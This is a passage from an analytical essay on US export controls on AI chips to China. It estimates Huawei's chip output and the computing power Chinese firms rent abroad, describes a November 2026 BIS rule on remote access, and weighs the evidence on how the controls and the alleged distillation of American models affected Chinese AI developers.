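Huawei supplies more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made computing power in ChinaTalk's count. Alibaba's chip arm T-Head is second, with about a tenth of Huawei's total, and the rest comes from Cambricon, Hygon, Baidu's Kunlunxin and several smaller companies.

"Chinese-made" chips have so far relied on foreign parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, found processor dies from TSMC in Taiwan and high-bandwidth memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled both. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, so output in 2026 is a poor guide to what China could make alone.

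Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. The 2026 chips would have the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, under 4 per cent of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship. Even at the ends of Epoch AI's confidence intervals most favourable to Huawei, the figure is only 6 per cent.

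Memory is the main bottleneck. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips are a version of the new Ascend 950 that replaces high-bandwidth memory with a slower kind that Chinese factories can make in volume. Another 430,000 are older 910Cs built with foreign memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in. Only about 240,000, or one in six, have high-bandwidth memory from Chinese manufacturers, and 80,000 more use smuggled memory. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

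SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, appears to have enough capacity to make Huawei's processors. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, conservatively forecast that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and calculated that Huawei needed at most 20,000 a month in its baseline scenario. But SMIC can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, so it fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects that disadvantage to last until at least 2030. A bigger chip could make up for it but is more likely to contain a defect. Huawei's 950 uses two dies of about 400 square millimetres, down from two of about 665 in the 910C, probably because too many large dies would have failed.

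Even the better version of the 950 does only about half the arithmetic of an H100, which first shipped in 2022. Huawei compensates by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascends across 16 racks into one fast system, while Nvidia's comparable product links 72 chips in a single rack. At ChinaTalk's conversion rates, 384 Ascend 910Cs equal about 295 H100s and 72 Blackwell B200s equal about 180. The Huawei system therefore does more total arithmetic but needs more than five times as many chips, which is a serious drawback because Huawei's main problem is that it can't make enough of them.

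Huawei also plans to stack layers of circuitry, but its first stacked Ascend chip is due in 2030, while Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips in 2028. Memory may hold Huawei back less by 2028. Nvidia's lead in usable high-bandwidth memory should fall from 73 times Huawei's supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, but its lead in computing per gigabyte of memory should grow from about three times to nine. On these projections, Chinese chips won't replace foreign ones this decade, at least if developers want to keep pace with American computing power.

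### Remote access

Renting is probably the largest route, and the one outsiders know least about. The 2023 rule that stopped Chinese firms from buying advanced chips through foreign subsidiaries still let them rent the same chips from others. In Johor, Malaysia, for instance, TikTok's owner, ByteDance, uses a large cluster through the American company Oracle.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese firms can use about 1 million H100-equivalents in this way, more than through any other route. It assigned ranges to known and reported projects in Asia, Europe and the United States, added a multiplier, largely a guess, for projects nobody has found, and drew values at random many thousands of times. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud companies what share of their computing power serves Chinese firms, and none would say.

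*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount between 670,000 and about 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper bound is more than three times ChinaTalk's total for all the routes combined. It starts from the capacity left after subtracting what American AI companies rent, and nothing in the reporting suggests that Chinese firms use anywhere near that much. According to the essay, the lower bound is closer to the truth if press reports are accurate.

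Distance from China probably doesn't stop Chinese firms from using this capacity for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts that they can, because signals take too long to travel between China and the data centres, but the delay that matters in training is between the chips, which can all sit in one building in Malaysia while the engineers work in Beijing. A reader commenting on the article made much the same objection and suggested that Chinese rules on sending user data abroad are the bigger obstacle. Analysts who spoke to VOA, the American government broadcaster, also treat rented chips as a way to train models. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group said that Moonshot and Alibaba rely on overseas data centres more heavily than other developers do.

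### Why training and running models need different chips

Jensen Huang argued, while he still ran Nvidia, that China already has enough computing power to build frontier models and could make up for weaker chips by using four or ten times as many. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* replies that total computing power is an incomplete measure. Huang's argument is stronger for running models than for training them.

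A frontier training run connects tens of thousands of chips. As the number grows, the chips spend more of their time waiting for data from one another, so ten weak chips do less than ten times the work of one. Huawei's software is also much less mature than Nvidia's. Nvidia won't service smuggled chips if a cluster breaks down. The most valuable sources for training are probably rented clusters of recent Nvidia chips, followed by smuggled chips and the old H800s. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, using 2.8 million chip-hours by its own account.

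When a developer runs a finished model, it can split users' requests among many smaller groups of chips. For each request, the chips first read the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. They then write the answer one token at a time, fetching the model's weights from memory each time, so memory speed matters more than arithmetic speed. Huawei designed its 950 chips around this difference. The version with slow memory is for reading prompts, and the scarce high-bandwidth memory goes into the version for tasks that depend on it.

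The H20 moves up the ranking most. ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at serving users. If each H20 counted as one H100, China's stock of H20s would equal 1.5 million H100s instead of 224,000. That would exceed ChinaTalk's figure for remote access, but the rented chips would need a new conversion rate too, so the comparison is only an illustration. Huawei's chips also look better on this measure. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the better version of the Ascend 950 and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar, although the B300 offers more than three times as much arithmetic per dollar.

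China may therefore have enough chips to serve its users but not enough of the kind it needs to train the next generation of models. Triolo called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on this.

### Whether the totals can be trusted

The day after publishing its count of chips, ChinaTalk published *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, in which another analyst made an estimate based on demand. This estimate also came to 2.8 million, though the two analysts hadn't compared numbers beforehand. ChinaTalk took the match as a sign that both might be on the right track.

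The demand estimate starts from the work that Chinese AI systems do. Serving all users would keep 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously. Chips that serve users are busy about 55 per cent of the time, so China would need about 431,000 of them. Training needs another 128,000, on the assumption that training clusters run for four months a year at 80 per cent utilisation. That makes about 558,000. The analyst then assumed that only 20 per cent of all the chips China has bought are doing anything at a given moment, and divided:

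558,000 / 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

The last step appears to count idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes chips that are idle between requests or between training runs. If 20 per cent of the whole fleet is active at a given moment, the total should be the number of active chips divided by 0.2. There are 237,000 active chips serving users and about 34,000 for training averaged over the year, which gives a total of roughly 1.4 million, half the published figure. Even without this problem, the result depends almost entirely on the 20 per cent assumption. ChinaTalk's range of 10 to 30 per cent gives totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million, so the agreement between the two counts is weak evidence for either.

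A Chinese government speech, which a ChinaTalk reader pointed out, offers another rough check. It put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. This equals about 1.6 million H100s if the speech counted 16-bit operations, and half that if it counted 8-bit ones. The higher figure is close to ChinaTalk's supply count of 1.8 million excluding remote access. So 2.8 million is a reasonable but rough central estimate of all the computing power Chinese firms can use, including remotely.

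### How China compares with the United States

ChinaTalk compares its total with Epoch AI's estimate that the leading chip designers had sold 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide. Chinese firms can use about 14 per cent of that, and everyone else has about six times as much as they do. "Everyone else" includes Europe, the Gulf and the rest of Asia, so this is not a ratio between China and the United States, though it is often taken as one. The Chinese share also includes foreign-owned chips that Chinese firms rent outside China. If that share is limited to chips inside the country, the ratio is about ten to one.

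The gap is even wider in new production. Nvidia's expected output for 2026 is about 25 times Huawei's and exceeds the entire world stock in ChinaTalk's comparison. If China gained only Huawei's chips in 2026 and the rest of the world gained only Nvidia's, China's share of the world stock would fall from 14 to about 8 per cent. American computing power is also concentrated in a few companies. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much computing power as the entire Chinese AI industry.

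For an American official who fears losing the lead, these numbers should be more comforting than the model comparisons. They also mean China can hold its share only by getting more foreign chips or more access to them. Because Beijing is turning away H200s, most of the increase would have to come from renting.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS moved against renting on 16 November 2026, with an interim rule that took effect three days later. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) presents it as a "logical extension" of the ban on selling the chips to Chinese firms directly. (Following an executive order, the text refers to "super intelligence" wherever earlier rules had "artificial intelligence".)

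The main provision requires sellers to get a licence before shipping advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide a significant volume of computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The requirement also applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places, or if the company gets access through intermediaries. BIS will judge applications case by case.

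It also applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre later starts renting significant capacity to such a company, its owner or operator needs a licence. Sellers have to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers. If the centre can't or won't supply this information, sellers must treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

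"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, BIS's measure of a chip's arithmetic power, at one data centre or several linked ones. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 H100s. That is far too few for a frontier training run but enough to repeat DeepSeek's reported V3 run in about five months, so the rule still allows training at the scale of late 2024.

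BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that picks which products or videos to show people. Social media companies are among the biggest Chinese users of AI chips, and a cluster that ranks videos could often do other work too. How much capacity the exemption protects will depend on whether BIS can tell what rented chips are being used for.

A separate provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the required reports are filed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says these reports are monthly. The exemption applies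 only to this provision, so an American cloud company that can bring chips into Malaysia without a licence still needs one if it plans to rent more than the threshold amount to a Chinese firm.

The rule also affects two of the other routes. It gives foreign chip factories fewer ways to show that advanced processors they make for certain designers fall outside the controls. This should make it harder for Chinese designers to get dies from companies like TSMC. BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter licensing.

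Data centres that already served Chinese customers got a 90-day grace period. According to VOA, BIS said in guidance published on 1 December that some of these operators must have permission by 17 February 2027 to continue serving them. Z.ai and Moonshot may have to delay their next flagship models as a result.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain, as it was for the order to Anthropic, because BIS had earlier advised that its regulations did not cover remote use. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had argued for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed the new power. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the government was divided over it.

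How much computing power Chinese firms lose under the rule will depend on how strictly BIS applies it. ChinaTalk estimates that they rent roughly 1 million H100-equivalents. Losing all of that would take away somewhat more computing power than the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026, but they might lose little if BIS grants licences leniently. BIS has promised only to consider each application, and the first deadline is more than two months away.

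## What the controls have done to Chinese AI firms

Chinese developers narrowed their lag behind American ones between 2023 and mid-2026, while the United States was restricting their supply of chips. This is good evidence for the first premise of the argument for limits, that Chinese firms keep making progress despite the controls. The controls may still have slowed them, although people often conclude from this progress that the controls have had no effect. A company can release a better model every six months and still be well behind where it would have been with more chips.

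The effect of the controls is hard to measure because nobody can observe what Chinese firms would have done if American chips and chipmaking tools had stayed on sale. Economists often estimate a missing outcome from a comparison group or from a trend that began before the policy, but neither helps much here. All the leading Chinese developers face the same restrictions on chips, so none of them can stand in for an unrestricted firm. BIS issued the first rules on 7 October 2022, less than eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so Chinese chatbot developers have almost no record from before the controls.

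The size of the effect matters because American officials who think the controls work can tighten them instead of negotiating.

### What else shaped Chinese progress

Chinese developers would probably have trailed American ones even with free access to chips, because they have less money. Kyle Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that both the controls and limited capital keep Chinese labs short of computing power. Alibaba planned to spend a little over $53 billion on AI across three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth* reports that Alibaba's free cash flow was minus 34.5 billion yuan (about $5 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, and that in August it launched a $10 billion share sale to pay for computing infrastructure. So some of the gap that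 people attribute to the controls is due to a lack of capital. The two causes are hard to separate completely, though, because investors are less willing to fund a developer that can't get chips.

The skill of Chinese researchers can hide the loss of some computing power. They made up as much as half of the researchers represented at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022, and they would have built good models with or without the controls.

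Distillation and leaks can also hide a loss. A developer that trains on the answers of Anthropic's Claude needs less computing power of its own to reach a given level, and one that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia still has access to them. A strong model from either developer is little evidence of what the controls would do if they worked as intended.

The capability gap also depends on how fast American developers move, so it can widen after a few good months at Anthropic or OpenAI even if nothing changes in China. Beijing's refusal to let in H200s makes it even harder to tell how much of the gap is due to the US controls.

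The controls never limited which Nvidia chips companies in Europe and Japan could buy, yet these companies haven't kept closer to the American frontier than Chinese ones have. Access to chips is clearly not enough to keep up. But the comparison is rough and doesn't show that the controls did Chinese firms no harm, because no European or Japanese developer has had China's combination of engineers, domestic market and state support.

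### Shortages before November 2026

Before the November rule, the most visible signs of a shortage came from running models rather than training them. A few days after launching Kimi K2 in July 2025, Moonshot publicly admitted that the model was very slow, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. DeepSeek had reportedly postponed a launch to avoid the same problem.

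The problem was still there a year later. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions shortly after releasing Kimi K3 in July 2026, then apologised in October for limiting use of Kimi K3.1 Pro. In mid-November DeepSeek restricted the length of documents its chatbot would read. Unnamed people familiar with the matter said DeepSeek was moving computing power from its users to training.

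These cases are only moderate evidence about the controls, because American developers have also rationed popular new models. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba gave the same newspaper stronger evidence, also anonymously. They said that research, and especially the release of new models, had repeatedly slowed over the past year, partly because they lacked computing power. During that year the gap in months stayed roughly the same or shrank. Both can be true if the firms gained enough from efficiency and outside help to make up for the delays.

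Tencent made a similar complaint in 2025, saying that chip shortages were holding back its cloud business because it was keeping AI chips for its own use instead of renting them to customers. The shortage seems to have eased in 2026. The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won't hurt cloud revenue* puts Tencent's capital expenditure for the first nine months of 2026 at 166 billion yuan, more than twice the total for 2025. A company that can't get equipment doesn't usually double its spending on it, although higher prices could account for part of the increase.

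DeepSeek has adjusted the most. It trained V3 on H800s that were legal when Nvidia sold them, and unnamed sources say it is training its next flagship, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips. This requires moving its software from CUDA, the programming system for Nvidia's chips, to Huawei's equivalent, CANN. If V5 turns out well, it will be the best evidence so far that Chinese chips can handle a frontier training run. Even then, rewriting the software will have taken engineers' time away from improving the model. DeepSeek also has to wait more than a year for the latest Chinese chips, according to a Maybank analyst in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*.

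### What the firms have said since the November rule

Moonshot may have the most to lose from the limits on remote access. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites a person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations, who said the company rents its computing power for training and prefers foreign providers. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so its next major model would normally come out around January 2027. According to this person, Moonshot expects the interval between releases to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its foreign computing power, which would delay Kimi K4 until at least mid-2027.

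That forecast is a worst case from one unnamed source. BIS may grant some licences, and data centres that already serve Moonshot can continue without a licence until 17 February 2027. But the company appears to expect trouble. It reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, increased its efforts to rent in Europe and planned to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. Renting in Europe may not help much, because the licence requirement for large Chinese customers applies there too.

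Two unnamed people said that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but it hadn't done so by 26 November. The rule can't explain much of the delay up to then, because it had been in force for only a week and gave existing providers a 90-day grace period. One of the two people blamed American safeguards against distillation for part of the delay, and thought the rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

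Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in the meantime, on 23 November. It built the model on an existing 750-billion-parameter base and says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. If outside tests confirm this, Z.ai has found a way to keep improving its models without a large new training run, at least for one release.

Tencent and Alibaba discussed the rule on earnings calls, where executives speak under their own names and have a legal duty not to mislead investors. However, blaming a foreign government is also a convenient way to explain a late product. On 18 November Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that development of the company's next Hunyuan model would probably slow down. ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) quotes him as saying that the rule "sets everyone back in China". According to *騰訊業績會*, from the Hong Kong news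 site HK01, Lau also said that Tencent could no longer supply high-end GPUs abroad itself but might work with partners in other regions.

Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, was much less worried about revenue. Tencent's cloud customers mainly run finished models, and he said the company could do this on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. The two statements are compatible, because running a model demands less of chips than training one.

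Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the next day that the company might scale back its data-centre plans, which had targeted more than 20 gigawatts of capacity worldwide by 2032. He also said that Alibaba was training its next generation of Qwen models on chips from its subsidiary T-Head, according to *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. He said the pace of model development would become "more controllable" with more capacity in 2027 and 2028. Fong reports in *Alibaba bets on T-Head chips as US closes remote AI compute loophole* that Alibaba expects most of its new AI processors to be Chinese from 2027.

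This is the best sign that a large Chinese company can train on its own hardware, but Wu did not say how much of the training runs on T-Head chips or how long it takes. Alibaba also has a reason to promote the chips, because it had confidentially filed to list T-Head in Hong Kong earlier that month.

Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. This is probably the same deal that an unnamed source described to Hindustan Times, in which a Singaporean firm, Aolani Cloud, would own the chips. At $40,000 a chip, the price Epoch AI assumes for Nvidia's B300, the loan would buy 12,000 chips, or about 30,000 H100-equivalents if each has roughly the computing power of a B200. That is around 3 per cent of what ChinaTalk thinks Chinese firms rent abroad, so the pause matters mostly because it suggests that lenders now see such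 projects as risky.

The rule will probably hurt start-ups more than large companies. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to hold big stocks of advanced Nvidia chips and are first in line for the best Chinese ones, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai are unprofitable and need new models to raise money. A delayed model could leave a start-up with less money for chips, which would delay the next model. This matters for the capability gap because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai built most of the models that brought China close to the American frontier in 2026.

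Companies that mainly use AI models have little to fear from the controls. In The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, Jia Zijian, founder of the education company Inspired AI, said that few such firms train their own models and that those that do don't need very powerful chips. Bob Chen, a Shanghai investor, was gloomier about the model developers, calling the chip rule and the American measures against distillation a "total lockdown" in the short term.

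### Whether the controls leaked too much to matter

Some critics think the controls were never tight enough to slow Chinese firms down. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) pointed to Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, which ran on H20s, chips that Nvidia could legally sell to China. It argued that better software and modelling techniques had eroded the American advantage by letting Chinese firms do more with weaker chips. Nvidia sold many H20s to China, and Brookings puts its revenue from them at $12 billion to $15 billion in 2024.

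Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek's V3 are good evidence that BIS set its early limits too high to keep Chinese firms away from the frontier. They are much weaker evidence that restricting chips doesn't work, because the firms used chips that Washington had chosen not to restrict. Their use of remote access is weak evidence for the same reason, since it was legal until November 2026. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggling another fifth. On those figures, Chinese firms would have had little more than half as much computing power if the United States had closed both routes and they had found no replacement.

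A supporter of the controls told The Cipher Brief that they impose "a large differential cost" on China despite the smuggling. The behaviour of Chinese buyers supports this. Firms would not run the legal risks of smuggling, train models in Malaysia or wait a year for a processor inferior to Nvidia's if they could get all the chips they wanted. Gaps in the controls let Chinese models stay fairly close to the frontier, but the firms were still short of chips.

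The November rule should show how much Chinese firms gained from renting computing power abroad. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress projected that the computing power they could rent there would grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. This provides a baseline recorded in advance, which is rare. If BIS refuses most licences, the difference between 2.8 million and the amount Chinese firms are renting at the end of 2027 will be a fair first estimate of the rule's effect on supply. It would not show what the firms would have done with the chips.

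### Whether the controls backfired

The essay in The Cairo Review goes further and argues that the controls made China stronger by speeding up its technology. It claims that even Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, now more or less admits this. But it accepts that the controls will make it harder for Chinese firms to get large amounts of advanced computing power until Chinese chipmakers catch up.

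The weak version of the claim is that the controls pushed Chinese firms into responses that made up for part of the harm. The strong version is that those responses did more good than the controls did harm, so China is now ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Most of the evidence, which concerns efficiency, open release and domestic chips, supports only the weak version.

Chinese labs have worked hard on efficiency. Many of their models use a mixture of experts, a design that activates only some of the parameters for each token. DeepSeek developed a form of attention, the step in which a model relates the parts of a text to one another, that needs less computation, and Z.ai adopted it. Alibaba and Moonshot store their models' numbers with as few as four bits each, which saves memory at some risk to quality. Chan thinks efficiency is more central to research in China than in the United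 States, largely out of necessity. That is plausible, but American companies use the same kinds of methods, and a rival with six times as many chips can also use any efficient technique a Chinese lab publishes.

The controls may also have encouraged open release. Mint explains that a developer without the chips to serve customers can publish its model's weights, letting companies elsewhere run it on hardware the developer isn't allowed to buy. But Beijing was promoting open source before October 2022, and giving a model away is also a good way for a newcomer to win users.

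Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, have tried to measure both responses. For open release, they looked at four American policy events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 and the export-control packages of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. They counted forks on GitHub, a site where developers share code. A fork is a copy of a project that a developer makes in order to use or change it. For each event they compared China with the United States and language-model projects with other software:

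effect = (ΔChina, language models − ΔUS, language models) − (ΔChina, other − ΔUS, other)

Here Δ is the change in average weekly forks per project since the week before the event. Subtracting the second bracket removes the effect of anything that made Chinese developers busier on GitHub in general. Before that subtraction, average weekly forks per language-model project rose by 0.143 in the Chinese series and 0.012 in the American one, a difference of about one extra fork a week for every eight projects. This difference was largest around the events that directly restricted advanced chips.

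The study's main weakness is that it separates Chinese developers from American ones by time of day, assigning forks up to hour 17 to China and later ones to the United States. If the times are in Universal Time, which GitHub's public records use, the Chinese series runs from 8 a.m. to nearly 2 a.m. in Beijing. It also includes the whole working day in India and most of Europe, and the morning in New York. Much of the "Chinese" increase could therefore have come from other countries. The last event, the controls of December 2024, has a further problem. DeepSeek released V3 less than four weeks later, and a popular new Chinese model would have attracted attention even without the controls.

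To measure research on efficiency, Jin and colleagues counted papers on topics such as compressing models or running them on small devices. They subtracted American contributions from Chinese ones and tracked how the difference changed after the third quarter of 2022. It rose, which they read as a shift of emphasis in Chinese research. But the study also reports that Chinese output was growing quickly across AI as a whole, and because the measure uses numbers of papers rather than shares, the difference could have risen in almost any topic. A comparison with AI topics unrelated to efficiency would show whether the emphasis shifted, but the published figure doesn't include one.

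Jin and colleagues claim only that containment is associated with these changes. Their results on adoption don't depend on what caused the shift to openness. They find that American and Chinese researchers mention Chinese open models in papers at broadly similar rates, although the models hardly appear in American patents. Open release has given Chinese developers influence over the tools that American researchers use.

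Studies of individual companies offer little support for the claim that restrictions make firms innovate more. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, matched Chinese companies on the US Entity List with similar companies that were not on it, using data from 2015 to 2022. Being put on the list did not increase a firm's research and development spending, either in total or relative to the firm's size. However, the data include less than three months of the AI chip controls and cover sanctioned firms in general rather than AI developers.

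Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, note that there is little evidence on how controls affect the finances of the companies they target. They use a large database of company accounts to compare firms on the Entity List with firms that are not on it. The method suits the Entity List because the list names particular firms. It would be much harder to apply to the chip controls, which cover the whole country and so leave no unrestricted Chinese firms for comparison.

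The case that the controls backfired is strongest for Chinese chipmaking. Nvidia had at least 90 per cent of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023. By 2025, Chinese suppliers had 41 per cent, according to figures Chan cites. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports a forecast of 50 per cent for 2026, and the bank UBS expects almost 90 per cent in 2028. Chan argues that American measures, beginning with the first Trump administration's restrictions on Huawei, led Beijing to prioritise self-sufficiency across the whole supply chain. He thinks the controls slow Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking over the medium and long term.

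These market shares exaggerate how much Chinese production has grown. Suppose Chinese firms supply 41 of every 100 chips sold in China and imports supply the other 59. If imports fall to 10, the Chinese share rises to 80 per cent even though Chinese firms supply no more chips than before. China blocks H200s at its own border, so its domestic share would be high even if production had not grown.

Restricting Nvidia's sales gives Huawei customers it would otherwise have had to win, but restricting chipmaking tools limits what Huawei can make for them. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* argues that without the tool restrictions, Beijing would probably have put more public money into SMIC, making it the second-largest producer of advanced AI chips after TSMC. In that scenario, Western firms would then have invested less, as they did in older kinds of chips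 when Chinese factories expanded.

This story is speculative, but it fits the current bottlenecks better than the strong version of the backfire claim. The Maybank analyst says SMIC is running at 98 per cent of capacity. CXMT, the leading Chinese memory maker, has begun to produce a generation of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean companies shipped in 2022, and only a fifth of its output is usable. Demand for Chinese chips is not the problem. China also wanted its own chip industry well before the controls; in 2014 it set a goal of leading all major parts of the business by 2030. The controls have probably made Beijing more determined and Chinese chips scarcer. Chan's long-term forecast could still be right, since a supply chain takes many years to build.

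### Distillation

American companies also say that Chinese developers have made progress by copying American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Chip controls do little to stop this because it requires access to an American model rather than American hardware, although the developer still needs chips for the training.

*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, collects Anthropic's accusations. In February and June 2026, Anthropic said that four Chinese companies had used about 49,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude.

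| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | more than 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | more than 13 million |
| Moonshot | more than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 |

In September, Anthropic raised the total to nearly 200 million and named Z.ai among those responsible. OpenAI said it had disrupted an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and linked part of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot.

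Nobody outside these companies has verified the numbers. Only Anthropic and OpenAI can see the logs, and they compete with the firms they accuse. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3, telling a Chinese newspaper in July that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. But the unnamed person who described Moonshot's operations to The Business Times said that safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI had slowed the company down, and that it had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead. The two accounts could both be true, since a company can distil a good deal and still owe its latest improvement to a better design.

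How much distillation helped is unknown. SCSP doesn't try to estimate it, but accepts that Chinese engineers have made real advances and warns that benchmarks can't separate those from gains due to copying. Its chart, which uses Epoch AI's index, shows the gap falling from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then growing to about 9 by November 2025. Most of the catching up therefore came before the campaign attributed to Alibaba, which ran from April to June 2026 and accounts for well over half of the exchanges in the table. However, earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed.

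The amount of alleged distillation doesn't track the quality of the models either. MiniMax supposedly had nearly four times as many exchanges as Moonshot and almost 90 times as many as DeepSeek, yet Moonshot and DeepSeek built stronger models. This is weak evidence because the counts are minimums for different periods, but if distillation were the main cause of Chinese progress, the heaviest users would probably have better models. Chan reaches a similar view from Chinese labs' published research, which American researchers recognise as original.

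Distillation seems most useful late in development. A developer first pretrains a model on a huge amount of text, which takes most of the computing power, and then refines it for tasks such as coding in post-training. Chan told VOA that measures against distillation affect post-training and so slow intermediate releases fairly soon. Limits on remote access mainly affect the pretraining of new flagship models, so their effects should take longer to appear. A flagship model also needs post-training, which may be why the safeguards reportedly delayed GLM-5.5.

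If Chinese models fall behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether stronger defences against distillation or BIS's restrictions on remote access were responsible. Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026, and BIS restricted remote access only weeks later. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, DeepSeek has reportedly had difficulty because American developers now hide more of their models' reasoning.

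Distillation can bring a developer close to the frontier quickly, but a developer that depends on copying needs someone else to be ahead. The more of China's progress distillation explains, the less reason Americans have to fear that China will overtake the United States, however small the gap becomes. Chinese labs would need their own advances to take the lead, and the evidence suggests that they have some.

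### How well the first premise holds

The first premise holds from October 2022 to October 2026. Chinese firms produced much better models, and on most measures they ended the period fewer months behind the American frontier than they had been in 2023 or 2024. The controls still very likely slowed them down. Their engineers say so, and their efforts to get foreign chips are hard to explain otherwise.

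By mid-2026 the best Chinese models were about four to eight months behind the best American ones. That lag is a rough upper limit on how far the controls had set China back, assuming that without them Chinese developers would not have overtaken American ones and American developers would have moved at the same pace. The controls probably caused only part of the lag, since Chinese developers also had less money. A moderate delay like this is consistent with everything the firms and their engineers have reported.

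For the period since 16 November 2026, the premise is a forecast. The paused loan and Moonshot's abandoned deal have already happened, but the warnings about Kimi K4, GLM-5.5, Hunyuan and Alibaba's data centres are predictions, several from unnamed sources. Most of the analysts quoted in these reports expect a near-term setback, and Chan expects the gap to widen. Chinese firms also have ways to limit the damage. The large companies can draw on their stockpiles, Beijing could release H200s reportedly in Hong Kong, and middlemen may be able to lease chips in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan.

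Chinese models will almost certainly keep improving in 2027, so the premise will remain literally true. But the argument for limits depends on Chinese firms improving fast enough to threaten the American lead. That is considerably less certain than it was in July, when Kimi K3 scored only a few points below Claude Fable 5 on broad benchmark indexes. The first real evidence should come from the release dates of Kimi K4 and GLM-5.5, and from the performance of a DeepSeek model trained on Huawei's chips.

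## What the United States fears and how it has reacted

The second premise of the argument for limits is that Chinese progress makes American leaders fear for their lead. They do say that the lead matters. In April 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, told a hearing that the United States had to keep "a decisive lead", according to Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026). It is less clear that the fear grows when Chinese models improve and fades when those models fall behind, and even less clear that it has ever pushed Washington towards limits.

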